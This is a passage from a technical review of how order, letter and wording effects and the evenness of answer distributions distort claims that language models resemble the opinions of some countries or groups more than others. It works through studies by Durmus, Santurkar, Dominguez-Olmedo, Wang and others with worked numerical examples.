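The models generally failed this test, especially those trained with RLHF. Even when a model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, the model also tended to react to changes that don't affect human answers. Tjuatja and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a model's sensitivity to wording mirrors human response habits. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from the letter experiments, in which the models' preference for "A" did not behave like human primacy.

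#### A later test of agreement

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, thought that the rewording caused part of the disorder in the results. Questions that begin "wouldn't you" or "don't you" are ambiguous, since "yes" and "no" can each express agreement. The earlier acquiescence test had also used only 176 questions. Braun put far more questions to five later models, using plainer wordings: a neutral choice between two answers, a yes/no question, "do you agree" and "do you disagree".

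The table covers the 3,394 English questions, with percentages calculated from Braun's counts. Each column shows how often the model accepted the same proposition, such as that a contract clause is valid. In the last column, the model accepted the proposition by answering "no" to "do you disagree".

| Model | Neutral choice | "Do you agree" | "Do you disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% |
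| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% |

Every model accepted the proposition less often when asked whether it agreed. A model that answered only according to content would have the same figure across its row. The drop is the opposite of acquiescence, which adds about 10% in people, according to an estimate that Braun cites.

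Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The "do you disagree" results do not fit that conclusion well. Answering "no" to that question means accepting the proposition, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model rejected the proposition in the neutral version, and finds an increase for four of the five models. Compared with how often the models accepted the proposition in the neutral version, "no" became rarer for all five, and most of their answers were "yes". A general tendency to reject the proposition in the question would explain the English results better than a bias towards "no".

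Wording had large effects on the German and Polish questions, but in no consistent direction. All the questions came from legal texts and had right answers, so the same models might behave differently on questions of opinion.

Braun tested newer models than Tjuatja and colleagues did and found a more regular pattern in English, but neither study found that models reliably tend to agree with statements, as people do. Survey researchers' usual expectations about which way a wording will shift answers are therefore a poor guide to models. This affects comparisons between countries because many World Values Survey items ask how far respondents agree with a statement. A model that tends to reject statements will look more like the publics that disagree with them. Shuffling the answer options does not correct this, just as it does not cancel acquiescence in people.

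## 2023 and 2024: what remains when all option orders are averaged

To remove letter and position effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. After this correction, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every option on every census question. Averaging can itself make answers more even, so this result does not necessarily mean that the models had no preference between the options.

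### How the averaging works

The researcher shows the model a question with its options in one order, records the probability of each letter, and assigns each probability to the option that had that letter. After doing the same for the other orders, the researcher averages the probabilities for each option. In this invented example, a model says whether today's children will be better or worse off than their parents:

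| Options as shown | "A" | "B" | "C" | Better off | The same | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Better off, B. The same, C. Worse off | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A. The same, B. Worse off, C. Better off | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| A. Worse off, B. Better off, C. The same | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

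In the first order alone, the model appears 70% optimistic. Averaged over all orders, the figure is 41%, and most of the difference comes from the model's preference for "A".

The average is also more even than any of the three answers behind it, with a normalised entropy of 0.99 compared with 0.73, 0.86 and 0.92. Averaging tends to have this effect because the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies.

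The three orders in the table are rotations, which give each option each letter once. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used all possible orders where practical, while Zheng and colleagues mostly used rotations, which need only 5 prompts for a five-option question instead of 120. However, the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) points out that rotations leave mostly the same options next to each other, and that a model may read an option differently depending on its neighbours.

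### The census results

Before averaging, larger base models spread their answers more evenly than smaller ones. After averaging, all the base models had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question, regardless of size. They split their answers about equally on a person's sex, as the US population does, but they did the same on whether the person had given birth in the past 12 months, to which most Americans answer "no".

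The entropy of the instruction-tuned models' answers varied much more between questions, so the content of the questions had some effect. Their answers were still generally spread more evenly across the options than those in the census.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's order-averaged answers were from those of the US census, each of the 50 states and the uniform respondent. Averaged over the 25 questions, every model was closer to the uniform respondent than to any of the human populations. Instruction tuning did not consistently bring models closer to the census, although it seemed to do so for those with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were closer to the census than to the uniform respondent on only 6 of the 25 questions.

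This comparison is hard to pass on questions where most people agree. If 95% of a population answers "no", a model must give "no" more than 78% to count, by this measure, as closer to the population than to the uniform respondent. A model that gives it 75% favours the more common answer but still counts as closer to uniform. GPT-4 may therefore have favoured the more common answer on some of the other 19 questions.

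The census questions are also a strange test of opinion, because they ask about "this person" without describing anyone. A model that guessed well would give each answer a probability equal to its share of the population. The base models did not do this, which shows that the prompt did not draw out their knowledge of those shares. It is not evidence of their views on democracy or immigration.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also put the Pew and World Values Survey questions, which are more relevant here, to the openly available models. On Durmus and colleagues' similarity score, every model was more similar to the uniform respondent than to any country. This affects country rankings because a near-uniform model will most resemble the publics whose answers are most evenly divided.

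#### Filling in the whole questionnaire

The researchers also had models complete the entire census questionnaire, and each prompt included a summary of the earlier answers. They generated 100,000 simulated respondents per model, except for GPT-4, where cost limited them to 500. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the simulated respondents from real ones.

The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model, with or without randomised option orders. On questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies, a survey of voters, it was right at least 99% of the time. The models' answers therefore differed from people's in how they combined across questions, as well as in the totals for each question, and randomising the option order did not remove the difference.

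### Whether an even average means no preference

Averaging can hide a preference, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model prefers "most people can be trusted" to "need to be very careful" with log-odds of 1. *Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the ratio of one option's probability to the other's, so at log-odds of 0 the model would choose each option half the time, and at 1 it would choose trust 73.1% of the time.

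Suppose the model also has a pull of 3, on the same scale, towards whichever option is labelled "A". When trust is option A, the preference and the pull add up to 1 + 3 = 4, and the model gives trust a probability of 98.2%. When trust is option B, the pull favours the other option, so the total is 1 − 3 = −2 and the probability of trust is 11.9%.

The mean of these two probabilities is 55.1%. The averaged distribution has a normalised entropy of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for the underlying preference. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which converts back to a probability of 73.1%.

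How much of the preference survives depends on the strength of the pull. The underlying preference is the same in every row of this table:

| Pull towards "A" | Trust as option A | Trust as option B | Mean | A-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 50.8% | 0.49 |

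Researchers who use language models to judge which of two texts is better have described the same problem. *DIAL* (2026) proves that averaging the probabilities from both orders moves a preference towards 50/50 whenever there is an order effect, but keeps the preferred text ahead. *OSCAR* (2026) derives how much weak preferences shrink. With a pull of 3, their log-odds fall to about 18% of the true value.

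Averaging leaves the preferred option ahead, so it distorts a count of the model's top answers less than it distorts a similarity score, which compares the exact shares.

A-bias helps show how much an even average reveals about a model's preferences. The small base models often put nearly all their probability on one letter, so their average across option orders would almost inevitably be even, whether or not they had a preference. The larger base models often gave nearly uniform answers even with the options in their official order. This is better evidence of weak preferences than the average is, because a bias toward one letter could cancel a preference on one question but is unlikely to do so on many.

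*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of how models choose between pairs of outcomes, defends the plain average. Some models kept choosing "A" when the researchers swapped the outcomes. Counting this as a 50/50 preference explained the models' other choices much better, so the paper argues that choosing "A" in both orders is a learned way to express indifference. It also finds that order effects are rarer in larger models.

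But a model will favour "A" in both orders whenever its preference is weaker than its letter pull. If the pull is slight, such a model must be nearly indifferent, but with a pull of 3 it could prefer one outcome by as much as 95 to 5. The improved fit shows that averaging is better than using a single order, but it does not show that the model is indifferent.

### Estimating the letter preference and dividing it out

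PriDe, a correction by Zheng and colleagues, avoids this shrinkage by dividing out a model's letter preference. The researcher estimates that preference from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, by asking each one in all its rotated orders and averaging the estimates. The researcher then asks each remaining question once and corrects the result with that average. For 100 four-option questions, this takes 115 prompts, compared with 400 for averaging over rotations on every question.

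In the trust example, the estimated letter preference is 95.3% for "A" and 4.7% for "B". When trust is option A, dividing its 98.2% by 95.3% and the other option's 1.8% by 4.7%, then rescaling the results to sum to 100%, gives 73.1% for trust. Averaging the log-odds gives the same figure.

On knowledge tests, Zheng and colleagues found that their estimate of a model's letter preference changed little whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions. An estimate from one subject also worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. Opinion surveys may be harder because they mix yes/no questions with longer scales, and a preference estimated on four options does not apply directly to two.

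*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) notes that the published method uses ordinary averaging for the questions from which it estimates the letter preference. The answers to those questions are still flattened unless the researcher divides out the letter preference there too.

#### Access to the probabilities

PriDe needs a probability for every answer letter, including the unlikely ones. Commercial services rarely provide these, so Didenko and colleagues recommend changing the option order instead. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers and estimated the probabilities from the counts.

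Sampling works poorly when a model is strongly pulled toward one letter. If the model gives the answer "trust" a probability of 98.2%, there is about a one-in-six chance that all 100 samples will be "trust". The estimated probability of the other answer is then zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Small errors also affect a log-odds average more than a plain average. Suppose the service does not show the probability of "B", so a researcher has to guess it and records 99.9% instead of 98.2% in the first order. The plain average rises only from 55.1% to 55.9%, but the log-odds average rises from 73.1% to about 92%. When the probabilities are uncertain, the plain average is safer, even though it understates preferences.

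#### Testing the assumption

Both PriDe and log-odds averaging assume that, within a question, an option's content and its letter have additive effects on the log-odds. The *AnyJev Technical Report*, which recommends averaging logarithms, calls this model an approximation. If a letter's effect depends on which option it labels, neither method recovers the true preference. PriDe also assumes that a letter's effect is about the same on every question, because it applies one estimate to all the remaining questions. Log-odds averaging does not need this assumption, since it uses only different orders of the same question.

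Two orders of a two-option question cannot test the additive model, because some combination of preference and pull fits any pair of answers. The four versions of the trust item make a test possible because they shuffle letters and positions independently. If the effects add up, the average log-odds for trust in versions 1 and 2 should equal the average in versions 3 and 4. A large difference would mean that the correction is unreliable for that question.

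### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The near-uniform result holds best for the base models of 2023 and 2024. Their order-averaged answers contained almost no information about the questions, so those answers cannot support a claim that the models lean Western. For the larger models, the answers in the official order suggest that any preferences were weak in this format. For the smaller models, the letter effect was often too strong to tell whether this was also true.

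The instruction-tuned models responded to the content of the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that the models' averaged answers were spread more evenly across the options than people's answers were. Such an average could come from mild preferences or from confident answers that change with the order of the options, and telling these apart requires the answers from each order.

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as survey respondents, still repeats the finding that adjusting for order and labels moves models' answers towards uniform. Before adjustment, though, newer instruction-tuned models often give very concentrated answers. In *Prompts to Proxies* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash answered questions from a Pew survey 300 times each as an average American adult. The mean entropy was 0.0161, which means the model almost always gave the same answer to a given question.

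*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports a similar gap on six five-point items about how far people seek the best option when choosing. Without a description of a person to imitate, the model put 60% of its answers on the midpoint and never used the second or fourth option. The normalised entropy of its answers was about 0.53, compared with 0.95 for people's. This is the reverse of the census result, in which the models' averaged answers were more even than people's.

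Instruction tuning probably causes much of this concentration. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models to pick a number, and in every pair the tuned model's choices were less uniform. Asking a model to choose randomly may not remove the concentration. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), one model chose 7 in 97% of its attempts to pick a random whole number from 1 to 10.

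A model whose answers cluster on one option in a given order could still appear to spread them evenly once the orders are averaged. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scales shown to Phi-3-mini, a small instruction-tuned model, the model's mean answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used each direction for half of their samples. This balances the two ends of the scale, but the middle option stays in place, so a preference for the middle position would remain.

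#### A newer comparison with the uniform respondent

None of these studies repeats the census comparison. The nearest equivalent is *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection. The models predicted how a described group of people would answer. Instruction-tuned models wrote a percentage for each option. For base models, the researchers used the probability of each option's letter. *SimBench* does not average over option orders, so letter effects may remain, especially in the base models.

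A score of 0 means a model's predictions are as far from people's answers as the uniform respondent's are, and 100 means a perfect match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9, so at least some newer base models do better than the uniform respondent when the prompt describes the group. Ten models scored below 0, including the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, at −21.4.

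Hu and colleagues' score cannot support their claim that even the best model's predictions remain closer to uniform than to people's answers. The score is based on how far the model and a uniform respondent each are from people, not on how far the model is from uniform. A modest score can therefore come from too much confidence as well as too little. If people split 80/20 and a model predicts 97/3, the model scores 43, although its prediction is much closer to people's answers than to a uniform split.

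Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people gave the same answer. The benefit was smaller on questions that divided people more, and it disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. On the most divided questions, the base models made better predictions than their tuned versions.

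## Why evenly spread answers resemble some countries more than others

The uniform respondent has no opinions, but the similarity score still ranks countries against it, from the most evenly divided public to the most united. Base models' answers are also close to uniform once researchers average them over option orders. The models' country rankings could therefore reflect how divided each public is, regardless of what it believes.

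### The score of a respondent with no opinion

On a question with two options, the uniform respondent's similarity to a country depends only on how the country splits. With base-2 logarithms, the squared Jensen-Shannon distance between them is:

JS(P, U)² = H(M) − ½ (1 + H(P))

P is the country's answer distribution, U is the uniform respondent's, M is the midpoint between the two, and H is normalised entropy. The 1 in the formula is the entropy of U.

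If a country's answers split 70/30, the midpoint between that split and an even 50/50 split is 60/40, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The country's own entropy is 0.881 and the even split's is 1, so their average is 0.941. The squared Jensen–Shannon distance is the midpoint's entropy minus this average, which is 0.030. The distance is therefore 0.174, and the similarity, which is one minus the distance, is 0.83.

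| Country's split | Normalised entropy | Similarity to the uniform respondent |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 55/45 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 70/30 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 30/70 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Suppose these are answers to the question about trust. In the 70/30 country, most people think others can be trusted, and in the 30/70 country, most people think one needs to be careful. The two publics disagree, but they get the same score. The 55/45 country scores higher than both only because its public is more evenly split.

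With two options, entropy fully determines the score, because any entropy below 1 corresponds to only two splits, such as 70/30 and 30/70, and both are equally far from 50/50. Unless the country's answers are very one-sided, that distance is about ½√(1 − H(P)), which gives 0.172 for the 70/30 country.

#### More than two options

With three or more options, entropy predicts the similarity score only roughly. A country that splits 50/50/0 has higher normalised entropy than one that splits 80/10/10 (0.63 against 0.58), but it is less similar to the uniform respondent (0.56 against 0.59). The option that nobody chooses lowers the first country's similarity score more than it lowers its entropy.

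Unused options may be common in these comparisons, because Durmus and colleagues listed "Don't know" on some questions where the interviewers had not offered it. If a public is evenly split between the two real answers and nobody volunteers "don't know", its similarity to a respondent spread evenly over all three options is 0.56. If 10% volunteer it and the rest are evenly split, the similarity is 0.75. A near-uniform model will therefore look more like publics in which people often say they don't know.

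Averaging over questions weakens the relationship between entropy and similarity a little further. A country that splits 50/50 on half its questions and 90/10 on the other half has a mean entropy of 0.73 and a mean similarity of 0.81. A country that splits 79/21 on every question has a slightly higher mean entropy, 0.74, but a lower mean similarity, also 0.74. A country's mean entropy is a good guide to its place in the ranking but does not determine it.

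### The test on 60 countries

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for this effect in the data behind the original country finding. They used the same similarity score to compare the openly available models' answers to about 2,300 of the questions with the answers of 60 national populations.

The researchers found every model closer to the uniform respondent than to any country. They also plotted each country's similarity to a model against the mean entropy of that country's answers, for three large base models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B) and the instruction-tuned version of each. Similarity rose roughly linearly with entropy. The trend appeared when the models saw the options in their original order, and it was clearer after averaging over orders.

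The countries' mean entropies appear to lie between about 0.60 and 0.75. In a survey made up only of two-option questions, the uniform respondent would score 0.67 against a public with an entropy of 0.60 on every question, and 0.74 against one with an entropy of 0.75. This difference is small, but it is enough to affect how countries rank.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in US census data when they compared the models with the 50 states. The states ranked in a similar order of resemblance to each model, and those with the most evenly spread answers were the closest. Model size, training data and instruction tuning seemed to have little effect on which population a model resembled most.

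With the official option order, some models seemed much closer to the states than others, but most of those differences disappeared after averaging over option orders. Averaging hardly changed how the populations ranked by closeness to the models. Evenly spread answers would produce this stable ranking, so Durmus and colleagues could not rule out that explanation with their shuffle check.

#### How much the correlation can prove

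The base models' averaged answers were nearly uniform, so their similarity to a country depended almost entirely on how evenly that country's answers were spread. No assumption about training data is needed to explain the similarity.

The correlation is harder to interpret for instruction-tuned models, whose answers varied more with the question. If such a model leaned towards Western opinion, and Western publics were more divided than others, its similarity scores would rise with entropy even if evenness had little effect on them. The plot could not distinguish this lean from an effect of evenness.

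Each country's distance from the trend line would help to separate the effect of evenness from any further resemblance to Western countries. If Western countries mostly lay above the line, the model would resemble them more than the evenness of their answers predicts. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't report these distances. They describe the correlation in the country data as high but don't give a coefficient.

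The paper also states its claim about entropy more cautiously in some places than in others. Its discussion of earlier studies states that entropy "partially explains" some of the findings, while its conclusion states that alignment appears to be a proxy for a population's entropy "rather than an inherent property of the model". The evidence supports the stronger claim for base models but only the weaker one for tuned models.

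None of the 43 models in the study came from Anthropic, so the researchers did not retest the model that produced the original ranking.

### The same explanation for groups within the United States

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also applied their account to an earlier study of American groups by Santurkar and colleagues, which illustrates it more clearly because the groups are named. That study used 1,498 questions from 15 polls in Pew's American Trends Panel to compare the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups.

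#### A score that respects the order of a scale

Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. They number the options along the scale, leave out refusals, and calculate:

A(model, group) = average of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

W is the Wasserstein distance on a question, and N is the number of options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67, while one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. The Jensen-Shannon score would be 0 for both.

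This measure, too, favours divided groups. On a two-option question, the uniform respondent scores 0.95 against a group split 55/45, 0.80 against one split 70/30 and 0.60 against one split 90/10. On longer scales, the measure also favours groups whose answers sit in the middle. On a five-point scale, the uniform respondent scores 0.70 against a group in which everyone chooses the midpoint, and 0.50 against one in which everyone chooses the same end. Entropy alone does not account for this difference, because both groups are unanimous and so have an entropy of zero.

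#### What the study found

The table shows the scores of two OpenAI base models, ada and davinci, and two models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income below $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
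| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |

The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, Protestants, Roman Catholics and people with low incomes. The answers from OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. All the models' answers poorly matched those of some groups, including widowed people and those aged 65 and over.

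Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble one another because they learned from similar snapshots of the internet, and so from similar writers. For the tuned models, they point to the people OpenAI hired to give feedback, who were mostly young and college-educated. They add that they can't confirm this because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models.

#### The simpler account

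Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how evenly each group's answers to the Pew questions were spread. Among the income groups, people with low incomes gave answers closest to uniform. Moderates were closest among the ideological groups, and Protestants and Catholics among the religious groups. People aged 65 and over gave the answers furthest from uniform among the age groups, as did widowed people among the marital-status groups.

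The pattern matches that of the base models very closely, so the explanation about internet writers is unnecessary, though it could still be true. Evenly spread answers could also produce gaps as small as those observed. The model ada scored 0.026 higher with the poorest group than with the richest. If poorer people split 67/33 on a typical two-option question and richer people split 70/30, the uniform respondent would score 0.83 with the first group and 0.80 with the second.

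Near-uniform answers could also help explain two other results in the original study. The small model ada scored higher than the far larger davinci with every income and ideological group, which would be odd if the score mainly reflected knowledge of what people think. The groups that models resembled most also changed with the topic, and the nine models scored between 0.388 and 0.622 on a 0-to-1 measure of consistency. A near-uniform model would show this pattern if different groups were the most divided on different topics, but so would a model with a real mixture of views.

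#### The shift towards liberal and wealthy groups

The evidence is weaker for the instruction-tuned models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could be an artifact of order and label effects. They base this on three such models, Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models. With the Pew options in their original order, these models' similarity to a group did not follow the entropy of the group's answers. When the results were averaged over orders, it did, as with their base models and the other models.

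If the three models had given the same answers in every order, averaging would have changed nothing. Their earlier departure from the trend must therefore have depended at least partly on the order of the options. But averaging can also hide a real preference, so the result does not prove that the models had none.

The researchers ran the Pew questions only on openly available models, so the test did not include the OpenAI models that showed the shift. And text-davinci-003's answers were far from evenly spread. Santurkar and colleagues report that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. In one case, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

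To see whose views these confident answers matched, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution until most of the weight lay on its most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. Santurkar and colleagues also report that their results held when they changed the order of the options. Near-uniform answers cannot explain this model's position, so the evidence for a liberal lean is stronger for this model than for the base models.

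### Whether Western publics are more evenly divided

Evenly spread answers can explain why Western publics rank as most similar to the models only if those publics are more divided than others on these particular questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not show that they are. Their plot shows that more divided publics score higher, but they do not name the countries in the plot or the text, so readers cannot tell whether the United States or Australia is among the more divided ones.

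On the democracy question, the uniform respondent came closer to Turkey than to the United States, so it isn't safe to assume that evenly spread answers always resemble the United States more closely. But one question is weak evidence about the more than two thousand others.

Research in economics gives some indirect support for the idea. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, find that cultural diversity within a country tends to be greater where economic development is higher. They measure culture by people's answers to questions about values in the World Values Survey, according to *Diverse countries, diverse cultures*, the American Economic Association's summary of their work. The summary gives Egypt as an example of a country with a relatively homogeneous culture.

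If richer publics disagree more among themselves, a model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options should resemble rich countries more than poor ones. Many rich countries are Western, so the even spread could plausibly explain why a model resembles Western publics, but this has not been established. About 86% of the questions that Durmus and colleagues collected came from Pew, and Pew's questions about foreign policy or world leaders may divide publics differently from questions about family and religion. Even if disagreement tends to rise with wealth across many countries, a particular rich country may not be among those the model resembles most.

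The set of questions differs between countries, and this could affect a country's mean entropy as much as its people's opinions do. A country that happened to get many questions with lopsided answers would have a low mean entropy, even if its people were no more united than people elsewhere. This could explain part of the trend across countries.

Researchers can test this without a language model, by using the national answers Anthropic has published to calculate how similar perfectly even answers are to each country's. If the United States, Canada and Australia rank near the top, evenness is a serious alternative to a Western lean as an explanation for their high rank in comparisons with models. If they rank in the middle, evenness can't explain their high rank for any model.

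### Models that put nearly everything on one option

The explanation so far assumes that the model's answers are spread out. It does not fit well with a model like the one Durmus and colleagues tested, which assigned a probability of nearly 99% to choosing a good democracy over a strong economy.

A hypothetical model with no opinions puts all its probability on one option, chosen at random for each question. Against a country that splits 70/30, it scores 0.59 when it picks the majority's answer and 0.30 when it picks the minority's. Each happens equally often, so the mean is 0.44. Against a 90/10 country, the scores are 0.77 and 0.13, with a mean of 0.45. Against a 50/50 country, the score is 0.44 whichever option the model picks.

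The divided public therefore has no advantage. The table extends the calculation to less extreme models. Each model has no opinions and favours one of the two options at random, and the figures show its mean similarity to three countries.

| Model's answer to each question | 50/50 country | 70/30 country | 90/10 country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 70/30, random side | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
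| 80/20, random side | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 90/10, random side | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 100/0, random side | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

A uniform model scores 0.38 higher with the 50/50 country than with the 90/10 country. The gap shrinks to 0.11 for a model that answers 80/20 and disappears for one that answers 90/10. The higher score with divided publics comes from the spread of the model's answers, and a lack of opinions alone does not produce it.

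#### Averaging first brings the advantage back

The one-option model in the table is scored on one answer at a time. Suppose instead that a model always picks the option labeled "A", and a researcher shows it each two-option question in both orders. The model will choose each answer once.

If the researcher scores each of these answers and then averages the scores, the three countries get 0.44, 0.44 and 0.45, as before. If the researcher averages the answers first, the average is 50/50 on every question, and the countries get 1.00, 0.83 and 0.62. The model's answers are the same in both cases, but only the second procedure ranks divided publics first.

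This probably explains part of the result for the three unusual Llama models on the American questions. While the options stayed in one order, the models' confident answers would have kept their scores from following how evenly each group's answers were spread. Averaging over different orders would have made the answers that changed with the order more even, and the scores would then have followed each group's evenness. This is a guess, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't report how concentrated those models' answers to the Pew questions were before averaging.

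Averaging over orders is still the right way to remove letter and position effects. But a country ranking based on averaged answers needs a comparison with the uniform respondent, even if the model was confident in every order.

#### The choice of distance matters too

The Wasserstein score treats random one-option answers much as the Jensen-Shannon score does. On two-option questions, these answers have a mean Wasserstein score of 0.50 against every group, no matter how the group's own answers are split. Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for the census, behaves differently.

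If a model puts all its probability on one option, its divergence from a population is −log₂ of the share of people who chose that option. If the option is picked at random from two, the average divergence is 1.00 for a 50/50 population, 1.13 for a 70/30 population and 1.74 for a 90/10 population. The uniform respondent's figures are 0, 0.13 and 0.74, each exactly 1 lower, so the gaps between the populations are the same.

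By this measure, divided populations look closer to a model that answers at random, whether its answers are spread out or concentrated. That may be why even small models that put nearly all their probability on one letter showed the census trend before averaging. The result for US states can't be assumed to hold for country rankings of confident models, because those rankings use a different distance.

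#### What a confident model's score measures

For a model that puts everything on one option, the similarity score at least moves with agreement. It depends on what share of the public chose the same answer, as these figures for two options show:

| Share of the public that chose the model's answer | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 70% | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.77 |

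A confident model that agrees with a country's majority more often than chance will tend to resemble united publics more than divided ones. If it picks the majority's answer on three-quarters of the questions in every country, its mean score is 0.44 with a public that always splits 50/50, 0.52 with one that splits 70/30, and 0.61 with one that splits 90/10. If Western publics are more divided than others, such a model would resemble them less, other things being equal. If it still resembled them most, there would have to be another cause, such as agreement with what Western majorities think.

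The model that Durmus and colleagues tested was less confident on some questions, such as the one about sex between unmarried adults. Without a measure of its confidence over the whole question set, we can't tell how much of the country ranking came from evenly spread answers rather than concentrated ones.

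## 2024 and 2025: order and wording effects in chat models set against differences between countries

Durmus, Santurkar, Dominguez-Olmedo and their colleagues all read a model's answer from the probabilities of the option letters. Users of chat models see only a written reply, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that the letter chosen this way often differs from the answer in the written reply. Researchers who switched to written replies still found effects of order and wording. Some compared these effects with the differences between countries, which helps to show whether the effects are large enough that they could change a claim about whose opinions a model resembles.

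### The first letter and the written reply

Wang and colleagues tested six chat models on 414 Pew questions about public issues, taken from the set Santurkar and colleagues had collected. The models were three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. For each question, they recorded which option letter had the highest probability at the start of the reply. Then they let the model write the reply, and a classifier matched the text to an option or marked it as a refusal. The classifier agreed with human labels on 99% of the test replies.

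The letter and the reply disagreed on 66.2% of the questions for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals explain part of the gap, since Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the questions and the 70B version refused fewer than 10%. But the letter and the reply also disagreed on many questions that the models did answer.

Chat models often begin with "Sure!" or "I don't have personal opinions", which leaves very little probability for the answer letters. Suppose a model gives 99% to words that open a refusal, 0.6% to "B", and 0.2% each to "A" and "C". Rescaling the letter probabilities to total 100% produces a 60% preference for "B", although the model would almost always refuse to answer.

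Wang and colleagues also asked each question with its options in ten different orders. The table shows the entropy of each model's choices across those orders, under the least strict instruction. A value of 0 means the model chose the same option in every order.

| Model | First letter | Written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.62 | 0.43 |
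| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The written replies were more consistent for every model except Mixtral. Refusals may account for some of this, because a model that refuses in all ten orders looks perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B refused most often and also has the largest difference between the two columns.

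The instruction could greatly change which letter a model gave first. When it included a dummy question with "C" as the sample answer, Llama 2 70B's first letter was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the instruction asked the model to start with a single letter but gave no sample.

For chat models like these, a country ranking based on answer letters may reflect answers that the models would not write. Durmus and colleagues reduced this risk by writing the opening of the model's reply, a technique that Wang and colleagues did not test. But that opening also makes a refusal less likely, so the model may seem more willing to give an opinion than it is in ordinary use.

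Reading the written reply does not remove option bias either. *Look at the Text* reports that letters and replies matched for only one of the tested models, Mistral, and were about equally robust there. Shen and colleagues, as cited by Didenko and colleagues, put World Values Survey questions to ten models and found substantial option bias under every scoring method.

### A yardstick taken from national differences

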